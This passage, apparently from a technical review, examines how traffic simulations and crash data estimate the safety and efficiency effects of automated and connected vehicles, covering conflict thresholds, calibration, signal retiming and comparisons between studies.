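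Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a turning car clears the path of an oncoming car 0.9 seconds before that car arrives, the PET is 0.9 seconds. PET is most useful where paths cross. It measures how close the vehicles actually came, whereas time-to-collision (TTC) and required deceleration depend on what would happen if nobody reacted.

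TTC misses the danger of following too closely when the gap is not closing. Suppose two cars travel at 14 metres per second, 7 metres apart, a time gap of half a second. The gap is not closing, so TTC is undefined and the pair does not count as a conflict. Yet if the first car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the second does the same one second later, the second hits the first, because it needed a gap of 14 metres to stop safely. The score in *New microscopic indicators for evaluating traffic efficiency and safety* (Andreotti and Selpi, 2025) combines TTC with traffic efficiency, and therefore includes a safety penalty only when the follower is faster.

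An automated car that reacted in 0.3 seconds would use up 4.2 metres of the gap and stop with 2.8 metres to spare. The safety of the half-second gap therefore depends on the reaction time, which TTC ignores. A count based on TTC alone makes any closely spaced platoon look safe at a steady speed. To assess what happens when the leader brakes hard, an analyst has to simulate the braking separately, or at least report the time gaps.

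### How the threshold changes the count

To count conflicts, the analyst must set a threshold. Many studies use the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a program from the US Federal Highway Administration that searches simulated vehicle tracks for conflicts. By default, it records a conflict when the TTC is 1.5 seconds or less and the PET is 5 seconds or less. The 2.0-second case above would not count under this rule, but it would under the 3-second TTC limit that some studies use.

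*Studying the Safety Impact of Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measures* (Morando, Tian and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the estimated safety benefit depends on the time-to-collision limit used to count conflicts. The study simulated a large signalised intersection in Melbourne, with a limit of 1.5 seconds for any conflict involving a human driver and either 1 or 0.75 seconds for conflicts between two automated cars. For the same simulated driving, full automation produced about 20 percent fewer conflicts than human drivers under the 1-second limit and 52 percent fewer under the 0.75-second limit.

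The human-driven case had 863 conflicts an hour. The two reductions imply that full automation had about 690 conflicts below 1 second and 412 below 0.75, or roughly 280 between the two limits. If conflicts continued at the same rate between 1 and 1.5 seconds, a 1.5-second limit for all vehicles would give about 1,250, 45 percent more than with human drivers. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows that the choice of threshold could determine whether automation appears to reduce or increase conflicts.

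A lower TTC limit makes sense for cars that react faster. In the 12-metre case, a car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds needs a deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared, compared with 3.0 for the driver who takes a second, so the same TTC is less dangerous for the car that reacts faster. Ordinary ACC should not get a lower limit, because its response times in the Swedish track tests described earlier were 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, longer than the one second assumed here for a human driver.

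### From vehicle tracks to expected crashes

A conflict study usually follows these steps:

1. Run the simulation many times with different random arrivals, and save each vehicle's position and speed about ten times a second. Morando and colleagues used 20 runs for each case.
2. Calculate TTC and PET for every pair of vehicles on a collision course, and keep the pairs that meet the thresholds. A conflict that lasts for several time steps counts once.
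3. Classify each conflict by the angle between the two vehicles' paths. In Tumminello, Macioszek and colleagues (2023), *A Methodological Framework to Assess Road Infrastructure Safety and Performance Efficiency*, angles below 30 degrees are rear-end conflicts, angles above 85 degrees are crossing conflicts, and those in between are lane-change conflicts.
4. Divide the count by the distance driven.
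5. Convert conflicts into expected crashes, if the data justify it.

The fourth step matters because automation can change how much traffic a street carries. Suppose a one-kilometre street has 60 conflicts an hour when it carries 600 vehicles an hour, and 63 when it carries 700. Conflicts per vehicle-kilometre fall by 10 percent, from 0.10 to 0.09, but people on that street are exposed to 5 percent more conflicts. A city should report both figures. It should also report different kinds of event separately. Sekar and Nezamoddini's count of safety violations, for instance, includes red-light running, so it is not comparable with a count of TTC conflicts.

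The last step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the chance of a flood worse than any on record. The analyst takes every conflict with a TTC below 1.5 seconds and records how far below it fell. A crash is a conflict that falls the full 1.5 seconds, to zero. With a standard curve fitted to the smaller values, the chance that a conflict ends in a crash is

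P = (1 + ξ × 1.5/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the values spread, and ξ describes how quickly the most severe conflicts become rare. As an invented example, suppose an intersection has 400 conflicts an hour during 1,000 rush hours a year, and σ is 0.2 seconds.

| ξ | Chance that a conflict ends in a crash | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 1 in 94,000 | 4.2 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.4 |
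| −0.12 | 1 in 215 million | 0.002 |

A small change in ξ changes the forecast from four crashes a year to one in about 500 years. The method is reasonable for near-collisions filmed at a real intersection, where the analyst can check the result against several years of crash records. For simulated conflicts, the curve describes how the program's cars brake, and extending it to zero has little to do with how people crash.

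A post-encroachment time (PET) of zero is ambiguous in a simulation. One motorway study counted it as a crash, while Tumminello and colleagues deleted values of zero as processing errors.

### Conflict counts as the automated share grows

Simulation studies differ on the size of the effect and sometimes on its direction. Besides the Melbourne intersection, Morando and colleagues simulated a roundabout in Schenectady, New York. They used the traffic simulator VISSIM, with its standard car-following model for human drivers and adjusted settings for automated cars. The automated cars kept shorter gaps, varied less in preferred speed and followed the car ahead without the usual oscillations.

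Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, simulated 20 km of three-lane motorway around Granada, Spain, between 10 and 11 a.m. Their first mixed case had 75 percent human drivers, 20 percent cars with driver assistance and 5 percent cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person. Later cases increased the share of cars with higher levels of automation, up to a motorway with only fully self-driving cars. They used the 1.5-second limit when the following car was driven by a person or had driver assistance, and 0.75 seconds when it was more automated.

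*Potential impact of autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic from simulation* (Andreotti, Selpi and Boyraz Baykas, 2023) simulated a full day on more than 20 km of fast roads and ramps in Gothenburg, Sweden, using traffic measured in 2019. It counted conflicts using the same limits for all vehicles, including a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. The table shows the change in conflicts compared with traffic that has no automated cars. The Melbourne and Schenectady figures use the 0.75-second limit for pairs of automated cars.

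| Road | Following model | 20–25% automated | 50% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, signalised intersection | Wiedemann 99 | −17% | −28% | −52% |
| Schenectady, roundabout | Wiedemann 99 | 0% | −9% | −62% |
| Granada, motorway | Gipps | −19% | −48% | −94% |
| Gothenburg, fast urban roads | Krauss | +56% | +100% | +325% |

At the Melbourne intersection, the fall at 25 percent was not statistically significant, but the falls at 50 percent and above were. At the roundabout, only full automation produced a clear improvement. In Granada, the improvement was significant from the first mixed case onwards. Conflicts there had fallen from 3,251 an hour to 899 when a fifth of the traffic was still human-driven, and they then fell to 192.

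The reduction in conflicts also depends on the type of intersection. *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that at a 90 percent share of CAVs, conflicts fell by 48 percent at a signalised intersection, 98 percent at a roundabout and 100 percent at an intersection with priority rules. The falls were larger at the roundabout and the priority intersection possibly because drivers there have to judge gaps for themselves, so automation can remove more human misjudgements. But the study used a TTC limit of only 0.5 seconds for automated followers, so some of the fall comes from how it counted conflicts.

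Tumminello and colleagues simulated a two-lane roundabout in Palermo, Italy, under heavy traffic, with and without a lane reserved for CAVs. When CAVs made up 40 to 80 percent of vehicles, the reserved lane cut conflicts by slightly more than half. The advantage shrank when every vehicle was a CAV, perhaps because the team had set the CAVs to drive assertively, with small safety margins. Rear-end conflicts made up about 95 percent of all conflicts without the reserved lane and 85 percent with it.

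The comparison between the two layouts is more reliable than the trend as the CAV share rises. The simulator required a single reaction time for all vehicles, so the team used an average weighted by the CAV share. In one lane, this average fell from 0.95 seconds with no CAVs to 0.67 seconds with only CAVs. The simulated human drivers therefore reacted faster as more CAVs joined them, which real drivers would not do.

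### Why some studies find more conflicts at low shares

Mixing driving styles can be more dangerous than either style alone. Morando and colleagues' roundabout results can be used to check this because they list conflicts by the types of vehicle involved. If a quarter of cars are automated and cars meet at random, 37.5 percent of pairs consist of one automated car and one human-driven car. At the original conflict rate, these pairs would have had 168 of the 449 conflicts, but they had 270, or 60 percent more.

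Conflicts between human drivers fell to 165, well below the 253 expected from their smaller number, and the total stayed at about 450. As the share rises further, mixed pairs become rarer again and the total falls. At the Melbourne intersection, mixed pairs had about as many conflicts as expected, so the total fell from the start. The number of extra conflicts caused by mixing therefore depends on the road layout, and probably on how often drivers have to judge each other's gaps.

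Guériau and Dusparic found the same pattern in a larger-scale simulation. According to Miqdady and colleagues, the simulation covered a motorway, a national road and an urban network, and produced up to 30 percent more conflicts at low shares of automated cars but 50 to 80 percent fewer at high shares. Guériau and Dusparic concluded that congestion affected the number of conflicts more than the share of automated cars did.

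The rise in Gothenburg has a different cause, because it continues up to full automation. Andreotti and colleagues attribute it mainly to applying human thresholds to cars that react faster and brake harder. But they also found that the setting with the greatest effect on the count was the one that controls how early a car moves into the lane it will need later. This setting was 10 for the automated cars and averaged almost zero for the human drivers. When the team lowered the automated cars' value to 5, conflicts were lowest with 50 percent automated cars, and at a value of 1 they were lowest with 80 percent.

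The thresholds were the same in all these runs, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Early lane changes may also contribute, because cars that make them even in heavy traffic have to force their way into busy lanes. The hourly results partly fit this explanation. Between six and eight in the morning, as traffic built up to its daily peak, there were 28 conflicts with no automated cars and 195 with only automated cars. Over the other 22 hours, the totals were 24 and 26, so a study of off-peak traffic on the same roads would have found almost no effect. But heavy traffic cannot be the whole explanation either, because with full automation there were 58 conflicts between six and seven and only 16 between eight and nine, when traffic was slightly heavier.

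The Gothenburg counts should be treated with some caution. Only 1 percent of vehicles carried the simulated device that recorded conflicts, so the full-day totals were just 52 and 221. The paper also lists any braking among the conditions for a conflict. Taken literally, that would flag nearly every car, so it is unclear which events the team counted.

Andreotti and Selpi's later study used the same simulator and measured traffic from the same city, but its automated cars kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, braked more gently and had the lane-changing setting at 1. This time, safety improved as the share of automated cars grew, especially in dense traffic. The later study also covered a shorter road and used a different safety measure, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. Still, a city that relies on one result over the other is largely accepting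 that study's assumptions about how automated cars drive.

### Models that are built not to crash

The main objection to all these studies is that ordinary car-following models are built to prevent collisions, so the number of near-collisions may simply reflect the settings the modeller chose. The Krauss model used in Gothenburg illustrates this. At each time step, it calculates the highest speed at which a car can still avoid the one ahead:

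safe speed = vlead + (s − vlead × τ) / ((v + vlead)/(2b) + τ)

Here s is the gap, v and vlead are the speeds of the follower and the car ahead, and b is the follower's preferred braking rate. The follower's reaction time is τ, which the study also uses as its time gap. In the opening example, s is 12 metres, v is 14 metres per second and vlead is 8. With the average settings for human drivers in Gothenburg (τ = 0.83 seconds, b = 4.05 metres per second squared), the safe speed is 9.5 metres per second. With the settings for automated cars (τ = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 metres per second squared), it is 11.4.

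At those speeds, the human driver's TTC would be 7.9 seconds and the automated car's 3.5. The model therefore lets the automated car approach much more aggressively, and this assumption alone produces some extra conflicts. Other assumptions can just as easily produce the opposite result. Miqdady and colleagues' most automated cars make no imprudent lane changes and help others to merge, so they were bound to have fewer conflicts than the simulated humans.

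Two motorway studies summarised by Miqdady and colleagues show how much the estimated reduction in conflicts depends on the simulation settings. Both used VISSIM, applied the same 1.5-second limit to every vehicle, and compared fully automated with fully human traffic. Papadoulis and colleagues found 90 to 94 percent fewer conflicts with full automation, while El-Hansali and colleagues found 8.6 percent fewer. The roads differed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

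One reply to the objection is to add human error to the model. Andreotti and colleagues repeated their simulations with errors in how vehicles perceived the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and conflicts followed the same trend, so their result does not depend on perfect perception. But small errors in judging distance poorly represent the behaviour that causes many real crashes. In the opening example, a driver who looked at a phone for two seconds would hit the car ahead, and so would an automated car whose sensors missed it. To compare these two kinds of failure, a model must include both at realistic rates.

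Researchers can also calibrate the simulated human drivers against observed near-collisions, so that they produce realistic numbers of conflicts before any automated cars are added. These studies mostly used other measures for calibration. Miqdady and colleagues checked traffic volumes, travel times and speeds, and Andreotti and colleagues checked flows and speeds. Tumminello and colleagues matched the roundabout's capacity, and they describe how well simulated conflicts match real ones as an open field of research.

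The human-only results suggest how large the errors could be. Gothenburg had 52 recorded conflicts from 1 percent of vehicles, which scales to about 5,200 over the whole day, or roughly 220 an hour. Granada had 3,251 in one off-peak hour on a similar length of road, despite a stricter TTC limit. This fifteenfold difference is far more likely to come from the models and counting rules than from any difference between Swedish and Spanish drivers. If the human-only baseline is unrealistic, a percentage reduction in conflicts is hard to apply to a real city.

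The third approach is to use separate conflict thresholds for automated cars. This accounts for their faster reactions, but a lower threshold also reduces their conflict count even if they drive no differently. In Granada, highly automated cars were the following vehicle in conflicts 18 to 80 percent less often than their share of traffic would suggest, and some of this difference must come from halving their time-to-collision (TTC) threshold. Analysts should publish results using both a common threshold and separate ones. If conflicts rise under one method and fall under the other, the result is inconclusive.

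### Robotaxi crash rates

In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used real crashes to compare the company's driverless taxis with a human benchmark. The data cover 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million km) through January 2025. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. They also had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

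Differences this large are hard to explain away, but their exact size depends on the benchmark, which the researchers built from human crash records for similar vehicles, roads and places. People often do not report minor crashes, while American robotaxi operators have to report theirs. Researchers can add an estimate of the missing human crashes, which changes the result. For example, if robotaxis have 1 injury crash per million miles and police record 3 for human drivers, the reduction is 67 percent. But if police records miss 30 percent of human injury crashes, the true human rate is 4.3 and the reduction is 77 percent.

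The choice of human drivers for comparison is also debatable. An average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and cars too old to have automatic emergency braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The average is fair for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mix of trips, but less suitable for deciding whether the technology drives better than a careful person. Waymo also employs the researchers and supplies the mileage, but the crash reports come from a public federal database, so outsiders can check them.

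The data are much less informative about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would include less than one death on average. A fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below the human average. A fleet's rate also reflects one company's software in particular cities, so it can't be applied to another operator, and still less to private cars with ACC.

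### How people drive behind automated cars

In the Waymo comparison, injury crashes fell significantly at intersections, with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and in single-vehicle and secondary crashes. Rear-end collisions are not among these categories, as one would expect if human drivers still run into robotaxis from behind. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but has little control over the driver behind it.

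Fault is a poor measure of this risk because a car that often brakes unexpectedly can be hit more often without ever being at fault. Morando and colleagues cite an early analysis by Schoettle and Sivak, who found that self-driving test cars were not at fault in any of their crashes and that injuries were less severe than in crashes of human-driven cars. An estimate of the effect on a city still needs to count all crashes, whoever caused them.

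In the Granada simulation's mixed cases, too, humans were the following drivers in conflicts 8 to 122 percent more often than their share of traffic would suggest. The excess was greater when the car ahead was highly automated. With half of all traffic human-driven, for instance, conflicts in which a human followed another human were 19 percent more frequent than expected, and those in which a human followed a highly automated car were 58 percent more frequent. The simulated drivers could not recognise an automated car, so this difference comes only from how the car ahead moved. The longer TTC limit for human followers inflates their overall share of conflicts.

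Real drivers may change their behaviour as well. Several studies, discussed under lane capacity, found that people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Aramrattana and colleagues, cited by Andreotti and colleagues, tested drivers at a simulated motorway on-ramp. The drivers' speed, following gap and number of lane changes all depended on whether the surrounding cars were automated, and the changes varied with the situation.

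A small change in following distance can remove much of the safety margin. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision as long as its time gap is longer than its driver's reaction time. A driver who keeps a 1.5-second gap and reacts in 1.2 seconds has 0.3 seconds to spare. If that driver follows an automated car at 1.3 seconds instead, the margin falls to 0.1 seconds, a loss of two-thirds. Whether this leads to more crashes depends on how often the automated car brakes hard. If it brakes earlier and more gently than a person would, the shorter gap may not cause more crashes.

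None of the simulations above let human drivers adapt in this way. An analyst can test the effect by shortening the gap human drivers keep behind automated cars and adding occasional sudden stops at a rate measured on the road.

### From a few robotaxis to a high share

Robotaxi crash rates come from streets where almost every other driver is human, so they contain very little information about automated cars following one another. On the hypothetical street described earlier, where robotaxis are 6 percent of traffic, only about 1 car in 280 would be a robotaxi behind another robotaxi. At a 50 percent share, 1 car in 4 would be. Cars from different companies would also meet much more often, and each company has tested its software mostly among human drivers.

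The published rates also leave out crashes between other vehicles. Suppose robotaxis on that street have 80 percent fewer crashes per mile than the drivers they replace. If nothing else changes, total crashes fall by 4.8 percent. But if the other 94 percent of vehicles have 5 percent more crashes, perhaps because drivers swerve around stopped robotaxis, nearly all of that reduction disappears. The company's published crash rate would still be 80 percent lower.

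To detect such an effect, a city would have to compare all crashes in the district before and after robotaxis arrived. In a district with 1,000 injury crashes a year, chance alone typically changes the total by about 4 or 5 percent from one year to the next. A real change of 5 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance variation without several years of data and a similar district for comparison.

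When automated vehicles make up a high share of traffic, driving errors may also stop being independent. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars running the same software can all misread an unusual road marking on the same morning. A fault that causes one crash in a fleet of a thousand cars could cause hundreds in a fleet of several hundred thousand before anyone corrects it. Average crash rates from a small fleet cannot show how often this would happen, and the conflict simulations do not include such shared faults.

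## Running the simulation and explaining conflicting results

To forecast travel time, emissions and near-collisions together, a city needs one microsimulation that includes drivers, signals and routes. Published simulation studies disagree about whether traffic improves when 20 percent of vehicles are automated. Much of the disagreement comes from settings the analysts chose before the first run.

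### Choosing the area and the hours

The modelled area must be large enough to hold the longest queue. If a queue reaches the edge, more cars wait outside the model, where the program may not count their delay, which would make the most congested case look better than it is. The simulated period should start before the peak and continue until the last queue has cleared, because a run that stops during the peak leaves out the remaining delay of cars still queuing. The network starts empty, so analysts discard the first 10 or 15 minutes.

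A summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) describes a model of a practical size for one city district, covering 4 square kilometres of eastern Sydney with 37 intersections, 32 of them with signals. The researchers calibrated it to the morning peak using traffic volumes and signal data from 12 days in November 2019. They tested 11 CAV shares, from zero to 100 percent, with 11 trip tables, which list how many trips go from each origin to each destination. If they ran every share with every table, they tested 121 combinations.

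Simulating several levels of traffic demand is worth the effort, because automation saves the most time within a narrow range of demand, and a study that tests only one level may hit or miss that range by chance.

### Making the simulated human drivers realistic

Calibration means adjusting the all-human model until it reproduces traffic on the real street. The analyst first matches following distances and saturation flow, then traffic volumes, then travel times and queue lengths. The analyst should then compare the model with data from a day not used in the fitting.

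*Performances and Environmental Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a study of 10 km of Rome's ring motorway, is a typical example. The researchers corrected the trip table until simulated volumes matched detectors at four places, and they checked simulated speeds against measured ones. For volumes they used a standard statistic called GEH:

GEH = √(2(m − c)² / (m + c))

Here m is the simulated volume and c the counted volume, both in vehicles per hour. By convention, the model passes if GEH is 5 or less for 85 percent of the values.

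This test is lenient. Where detectors count 600 vehicles an hour, a model can be wrong by about 21 percent and still pass. The Rome model passed with an average flow error of 12.7 percent, which is larger than many of the effects that studies report when the share of automated vehicles is low.

The model also has to match observed speeds, not just volumes. If it carries 600 vehicles an hour at 40 km/h and the real street carries them at 15 km/h, the model has no queue for automation to shorten.

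*Evaluation of fuel consumption and emissions benefits of connected and automated vehicles* used a stricter method on 1 km of Hexing Road, an arterial road in Harbin, China. The researchers filmed the morning peak and measured speeds and headways. They then tried ten values for each of five driving settings and kept those for which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between the film and the simulation. The test compares whole distributions, so it checks the spread of headways as well as their average, although a small sample passes it easily.

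Ahnan and Yun (2026), in *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, simulated a Jakarta toll road with less realistic human drivers. They took the settings from ranges in earlier studies and set human drivers' headway to 5 seconds, while the default in VISSIM, their simulator, is 0.9. Three lanes of such drivers can carry at most 2,160 vehicles an hour, compared with 5,400 at an ordinary 2-second headway, so almost any automated car would improve the flow.

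Assumptions about human drivers can even determine whether a low share of automated cars lengthens travel times. In a motorway simulation by MANTRA, a European research project, automated cars with short headways did no harm when the human drivers were as aggressive as those filmed from a helicopter in Dutch rush hours. With "normal" human drivers, a small automated share lengthened travel times. Based on headways alone, automated cars should help less among aggressive drivers, who already follow closely, so the difference probably arises where cars merge or change lanes.

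### Setting the automated cars, signals and routes

Each type of automated car needs its own following rule. For CACC, the rule must cover what the car does behind a human driver and what it does when messages fail to arrive. A simulation that omits either one gives every CACC car the short gap it can keep only behind another connected car.

VISSIM includes three preset driving behaviours for automated cars from CoEXist, a European project that began in 2017. "Cautious" cars always drive safely, "normal" ones drive like humans with better sensing, and "all-knowing" ones predict what others will do and accept smaller gaps. The Rome study used the all-knowing preset and the Jakarta study used the cautious one.

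Bandeira, Macedo and colleagues, in *Potential Pollutant Emission Effects of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that earlier studies had given automated cars headway settings ranging from 0.4 to 2 seconds. With 5-metre cars and VISSIM's default standstill distance of 1.5 metres, a lane of these cars at 50 km/h would carry between about 1,460 and 4,150 vehicles an hour. A result for "automated cars" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the headway setting.

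The analyst should retime the signals at every share, including zero. Four runs then separate the benefit of automation from the benefit of new timings, as in this invented example of average delay:

| Traffic | Old signal timings | Best timings for that traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 30 percent automated | 57 seconds | 44 seconds |

The best automated case gives a saving of 27 percent over the human-driven street with its old signal timing. Its saving over a human-driven street with well-timed signals is 12 percent, which is the part due to automation. A study that never retimes the signals would report 5 percent. Cars should also be free to change routes in every case, including the all-human one.

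### Repeating the runs and reporting intervals

A random seed is the number that determines when the simulated cars arrive and how each driver behaves. Changing the seed simulates another equally plausible morning. In an invented example, delay averages 120 seconds over ten runs with human drivers and 114 seconds over ten runs with a 20 percent automated share, and single runs typically differ from their average by 12 seconds. The 95 percent interval for the saving is 6 ± 11 seconds, so these runs do not show whether automation reduced delay. With only one run for each case, a difference of 17 seconds in either direction would not be unusual.

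Narrowing the interval to ±3 seconds would take about 120 runs for each case. An approach that needs fewer runs is to use the same ten seeds for both cases, so that the same cars arrive at the same moments. If the saving then varies by only 5 seconds from pair to pair, the interval shrinks to 6 ± 3.6 seconds. For this to work, the program must draw arrivals separately from driving behaviour, because otherwise replacing one driver changes every later arrival.

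The interval reflects only random variation between simulation runs. It does not account for possible errors in the assumed headway or demand. Estimating their effect requires extra runs with low and high values of each.

### A worked case from Ireland

Guériau and Dusparic's 2020 study is unusual in measuring both efficiency and safety on a motorway, a national road and city-centre streets, all in Ireland. The SUMO simulator's website lists the study's files, so other teams can repeat the work.

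*Can Connected Autonomous Vehicles really improve mixed traffic efficiency in realistic scenarios?* (Garg, Johnston and Bouroche, 2021) compares earlier research, including a study in which Guériau and Dusparic tested CAV shares of 0, 2.5, 7, 20, 40 and 70 percent in free-flowing, saturated and over-saturated traffic. In their simulation, human drivers kept headways of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, cooperating CAVs kept headways of 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, and every message between cars arrived.

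The two lowest shares are the most useful for a city planning the next few years. If cars arrive in random order, only about 1 in 1,600 is a CAV following another CAV at a 2.5 percent share, compared with almost half at 70 percent. The low-share runs therefore test how automated cars interact with human drivers, with almost no cooperation between CAVs.

Low CAV shares made traffic less efficient, in line with the rise in conflicts described earlier. *Crash severity and rate evaluation of conventional vehicles in mixed fleets* (2020), which simulated a ring road in Geelong, Australia, likewise concluded that CAVs do not necessarily reduce the frequency or severity of crashes.

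Garg and colleagues then reran the motorway simulation, which covers a 7 km stretch of the M50 near Dublin, with a detailed model of the radio messages. They set the headway to 1.5 seconds for human drivers, 1.1 seconds for CAVs behind a human driver and 0.6 seconds for CAVs behind another CAV. Without CAVs, cars took 1.52 minutes per kilometre, an average of 39 km/h. The table shows changes from this baseline, calculated from their results.

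| CAV share | Time per km, all messages arrive | Time per km, 70% of messages lost | Congestion index, all messages arrive | Congestion index, 70% of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.4% | +1.6% | +1.2% | +1.8% |
| 40% | −8.0% | −3.7% | −17.9% | −8.1% |
| 70% | −10.6% | −1.1% | −24.5% | −2.9% |

With heavy message loss, a 70 percent share did less good than 40 percent. The likely reason is that about half of all cars follow another CAV at the higher share, compared with 16 percent at the lower one, so many more cars depend on the messages. The test was severe. Each CAV sent ten messages a second and only three arrived on average, and Garg and colleagues tried no milder loss. (Their summary attaches the penalties to the wrong shares. According to their table, message loss raised the congestion index by 11.9 percent at a 40 percent share and by 28.7 percent at 70 percent.)

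The small loss at a 20 percent share is hard to interpret. Longer gaps cannot explain it, because CAVs followed every vehicle more closely than human drivers did. The average headway setting fell from 1.5 seconds to 1.4 (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.16 × 1.1 + 0.04 × 0.6). Garg and colleagues saw the worsening near the southern junction, where short gaps may have left merging drivers too little room. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Improve Traffic Efficiency and Safety in Urban Road Bottlenecks?* supports this kind of explanation. In its simulation of streets that suddenly narrow, traffic became less stable when the first automated cars were introduced and more stable at higher shares.

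The loss could also be due to chance, because Garg and colleagues ran each of their seven cases only once, for half an hour of traffic. Computing time helps explain why. In *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023), which used the same motorway, a single simulation took over five days on a computing cluster. At that speed, running ten seeds for each of seven cases one after another would take about 350 days.

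Human adaptation is missing too. In a later doctoral thesis on the same problem, Garg assumes that human drivers react to CAVs exactly as they do to other cars, and counts only rear-end conflicts. If merging causes the trouble at low shares, that count would miss part of it.

### Five studies side by side

Yavuz and Ozen (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of the Impacts of Mixed Traffic Conditions on Urban Networks*, simulated two real city networks with defensive, normal and aggressive CAVs. They combined efficiency, emissions and safety into one score. Traffic with CAVs outscored all-human traffic only when the CAV share exceeded 60 percent on one network and 75 percent on the other. The table compares their study with the four others.

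| Study and network | Automated behaviour | Signal control | Demand | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: Irish motorway, 7 km | CACC, closer than human drivers behind any car | No signals | Measured, half an hour of the peak | 0, 20, 40, 70% | Time per km +1% at 20%, −11% at 70% |
| Ahnan and Yun: Jakarta toll road, 1.5 km | "Cautious" | No signals | Above the measured flow | 0–100% in steps of 10 | Speed 47 km/h at 0%, 28 at 10%, 63 at 100% |
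| *Performances and Environmental Impacts*: Rome ring motorway, 10 km | "All-knowing" | No signals | Measured, 6 to 9 a.m. | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | Speed at 100% up 25 to 154%, depending on the section |
| *Evaluation of fuel consumption*: Harbin arterial road, 1 km | CACC | No retiming described | Measured, morning peak | 0–100% in steps of 10 | Fuel −5% at 50%, −18% at 100% |
| Yavuz and Ozen: two city networks | Defensive, normal, aggressive | Not among the factors varied | Not among the factors varied | 15–90% in steps of 15 | All-human traffic scores best up to 60 or 75% |

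Differences between cautious and assertive driving explain part of the spread in results. Yavuz and Ozen give the clearest evidence because they varied the behaviour on the same streets. Defensive CAVs improved safety but reduced efficiency and raised emissions. Aggressive CAVs improved efficiency and lowered emissions but added safety risks, particularly at low shares. The Rome model contains only assertive cars, so it could hardly show the losses a cautious fleet might cause. Even so, speed on one of its uncongested sections fell slightly at a 25 percent share.

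The supposedly cautious automated cars in the Jakarta study followed more closely than its human drivers, who were set to a 5-second headway. The result is therefore not the opposite case it resembles, in which cautious cars slow everyone down until they take over the road. With full automation, 4,318 vehicles passed in the 3,000 seconds that Ahnan and Yun analysed, or one car every 2.1 seconds in each of three lanes. If the count covers both directions, the interval is 4.2 seconds, which is still shorter than the human setting. At an ordinary 2-second headway, three lanes of human drivers would have passed 4,500 vehicles in the same time.

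Other Jakarta results are also implausible. Between no automation and a 90 percent share, total fuel use fell from 165 units to 55 while the number of vehicles rose from 1,294 to 3,118. Fuel per vehicle therefore fell by 86 percent, twice the largest reduction in the ring-road experiment. Average delay fell from 54 seconds to 16 even though average speed also fell, from 47 to 40 km/h. Emissions were about 70 grams per unit of fuel at nearly every share, so they are not separate evidence. Low shares of automated vehicles may well worsen traffic in Jakarta, but this model is weak evidence that they do.

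Some gains come late because they depend on communication between vehicles. In Harbin, average speed hardly changed between CAV shares of 10 and 30 percent. At 50 percent, the road had 23 percent of its full speed gain and 28 percent of its full fuel saving. One car in four is a CAV following another CAV at that share, so both figures are consistent with a benefit that comes mainly from connected pairs. On the Irish motorway, CAVs also kept shorter gaps behind human drivers, and three-quarters of the saving at a 70 percent share had appeared by 40 percent.

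How much CAVs raise speeds depends on congestion. In the Rome study, full automation raised speeds by 25 and 43 percent on two uncongested sections and by 154 percent on a congested one. Congestion also explains why fuel use fell in Harbin while energy use rose in parts of Rome. The Rome study used a model that calculates energy use from average speed, with the lowest use at about 75 km/h. On the congested section, energy use fell until 75 percent of cars were CAVs, then rose again as speeds passed 110 km/h. In Harbin, full automation raised the average speed from about 34 to 45 km/h, still below 75 km/h. An average-speed model also doesn't account for the energy saved by smoother driving, so the Rome figures probably understate the saving.

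For a city, the largest gap in these results is their coverage of traffic signals. Three of the five roads have no signals, and neither of the other two studies reports retiming them for each share. In Erdağı, Silgu and Çelikoğlu's networks, described earlier, changing the signal control could multiply the loss from the same share of CACC cars. The table therefore doesn't show what a street would gain if the city adjusted its signals as traffic changed.

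*On Urban Traffic Flow Benefits of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of large road networks in Europe and the United States, with a substantial net gain from even a small share of CAVs and CAV speeds up to 300 percent higher than those of human drivers. On a single-lane street, a CAV cannot drive faster than the car ahead, so such a large difference suggests that CAVs had better routes, emptier lanes or different speed rules. Those advantages would shrink as more cars shared them.

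Results can diverge even within one study. Bandeira and colleagues simulated urban, rural and motorway roads around one European city and found changes in CO2 emissions from −18 to +4 percent, depending on the road and the CAV share. They then searched for the CAV driving settings that minimized nitrogen oxide emissions on the urban road. This search shows what a regulator might achieve by prescribing how CAVs drive, but it does not predict which settings manufacturers will choose.

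### Which thresholds to believe

Reports often summarize a simulation with a single number, the share of connected and automated vehicles at which benefits begin. This threshold deserves some trust if it results from a known mechanism that can be used to predict how it will shift.

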